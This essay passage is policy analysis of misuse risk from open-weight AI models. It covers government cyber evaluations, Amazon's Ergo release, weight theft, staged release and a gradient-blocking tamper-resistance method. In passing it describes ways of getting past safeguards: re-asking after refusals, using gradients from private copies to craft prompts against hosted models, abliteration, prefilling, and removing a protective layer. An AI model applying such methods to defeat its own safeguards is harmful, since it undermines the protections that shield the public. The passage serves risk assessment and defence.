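| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Asks for help | It refused none of the tasks |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Asks for help, and repeats the request after a refusal | Four to seven months behind closed models |
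| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Asks a hosted copy for help | It completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts |

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, but it couldn't finish the hacking tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because that model refused so often. The Next Web reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The model's refusal rate matters mainly for people who use Z.ai's service, while its capability when it complies also matters for those who run their own copy.

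AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar skills become available without safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times. They made no special effort to bring out the models' full skill, so they say their results are probably slightly too low.

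Price also affects which model an attacker chooses. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The Kimi K3 assessment was better timed. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI / CAISI published their results on 23 July. In the exploit test's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the hacking work. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run.

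These results are a fair guide to what an attacker could do with Kimi K3 without further training. They don't show what someone might achieve by training it on hacking. OpenAI tested this with gpt-oss and found that such training hardly helped, but the same may not be true of a different model a year later. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

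Amazon released Ergo, its first large open-weight model built from scratch, on 1 December 2026. Weeks earlier, it had called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards in AI (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). In January, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) had judged an earlier Amazon model safe with content filters and monitoring in place. That reasoning can't justify publishing Ergo's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without either protection.

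Ergo's licence lets people run, change and redistribute the model subject to an acceptable use policy, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). The policy gives Amazon grounds to act against a company that breaks it openly, but it is much weaker against someone who runs a private copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

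Ergo also shows how much an estimate of marginal risk can depend on the choice of test. In Amazon's (2026) published scores, Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro 74.2 to 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, so by that test the release adds nothing to what people could already download. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Ergo leads 65.4 to 58.6, which by that measure is a new high for open models. Neither test measures hacking, though Moonshot's experience suggests that programming and hacking skill tend to rise together.

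### When a hosted model needs the stronger attacker

A provider that only sells access to its model may still have to consider attackers who hold the weights, most clearly when it plans to release them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights just 11 days after launching it as a hosted model, so it had reason to prepare for such attackers from the start. A developer could instead train a separate version for publication, as Moonshot later did when it cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

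Some models are both hosted and downloadable. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo runs on Amazon's Bedrock service and that its weights are on Hugging Face. An attacker can use gradients from a private copy to craft prompts and then send them to Bedrock, much as the Gmail researchers used their copy of Magika. Amazon therefore has to assume that attackers on Bedrock know the model thoroughly.

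Safeguards on the hosted version are still worth having. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Most people who want to misuse it don't own a machine with that much memory, and Amazon charges only $3 per million tokens of output. For convenience, some will use the hosted version, where a filter can catch them, although others may find a company that hosts a copy without refusals.

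Theft is a harder case because nobody knows how likely it is. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights and proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Che and colleagues consider tampering tests a direct measure of the risk from leaked models, open-weight models and models that customers can fine-tune.

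Suppose a provider estimates a 2% chance that a model will be stolen during its useful life, and could train the model so that a stolen copy would do 10% less harm. The training would reduce expected harm by 0.2% of the harm a stolen copy could do. Better security that halved the chance of theft would reduce it by 1%, five times as much, and customers would notice no difference in the model. A thief who can break into a leading AI company probably also has the skill to remove the model's refusals, so the training may reduce the harm from a stolen copy by less than 10%.

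The provider should therefore usually test for theft without training against it. If a fine-tuned copy turns out to be very dangerous, the provider has a reason to spend more on protecting the weights. This advice would change if tamper resistance worked well and left the model as useful as before.

### Between hosting and full release

Staged release is one option between keeping a model on the developer's own servers and letting anyone download it. The developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later, so outsiders can find problems while the developer can still fix them. This works only if the developer allows enough time and is willing to withhold the weights. Eleven days was enough for two government institutes to run a few tests on Kimi K3, but would hardly be enough for a study like OpenAI's.

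Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain free to download. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank limit who can use their records. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the raw weights.

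Restricted downloads are safe only if everyone who receives the weights protects them. If 1,000 researchers have copies and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 20 researchers, it is about 2%. A sandbox avoids this problem, and its operator can see what people do, so the threat model is closer to that of a fine-tuning service. But running a sandbox costs money, and some research needs more freedom than it allows.

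A third option is to publish most of a model's weights and protect a small part. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to make that part block harmful fine-tuning. They insert a fixed layer that performs this calculation:

$$O(h) = \big((hW)\,h^{\top}\big)\,h$$

Here h is the list of activations for one token, h⊤ is the same list written as a column, and W is a table of numbers that training can't change. The part in the outer brackets is a single number, so the layer only rescales h. A second component reverses the rescaling to keep the model's answers almost the same.

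During fine-tuning, every term in the gradient that passes back through the layer contains either hW or hW⊤, where W⊤ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The developer chooses W so that both are close to zero for a collection of harmful examples. Almost no gradient then reaches the earlier layers, so they learn almost nothing from those examples. The program cuts off the gradient whenever a measure based on hW falls below a chosen threshold. Harmless examples mostly stay above the threshold, so honest users can still fine-tune the model. In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate close to its original level.

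The result depends on a narrow threat model. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with one 80 GB GPU and about 100 harmful examples, and they exclude anyone who removes, bypasses or replaces the protected part. They argue that doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But an attacker could do it easily if the part were just another layer in a downloaded file. The method therefore needs encryption or some other way to lock the layer in place, which the experiments didn't test. Abliteration and prefilling don't use gradients, so blocking gradients shouldn't stop them.

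### Official guidance and law

No government has settled which attacker a developer must assume. In the United States, NIST's January 2025 draft guidance on managing misuse risk recommends that developers consider marginal risk and plan for theft of the weights, but the guidance is voluntary. A 2026 White House framework for reviewing models' hacking ability was also voluntary and, according to The Next Web, left out open models.

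The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Since developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling the people who build on the model about its risks.

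Companies' own policies fill some of the gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The policies set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, and commit the companies to testing whether their models are approaching those thresholds. The list includes Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make many of the strongest open-weight models.

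Companies that do set thresholds can still reach different decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, was free to download. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't measure the risk that concerned Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But once R1 was released, anyone measuring marginal risk had to include it in the baseline, whether or not DeepSeek had tested it for such dangers.
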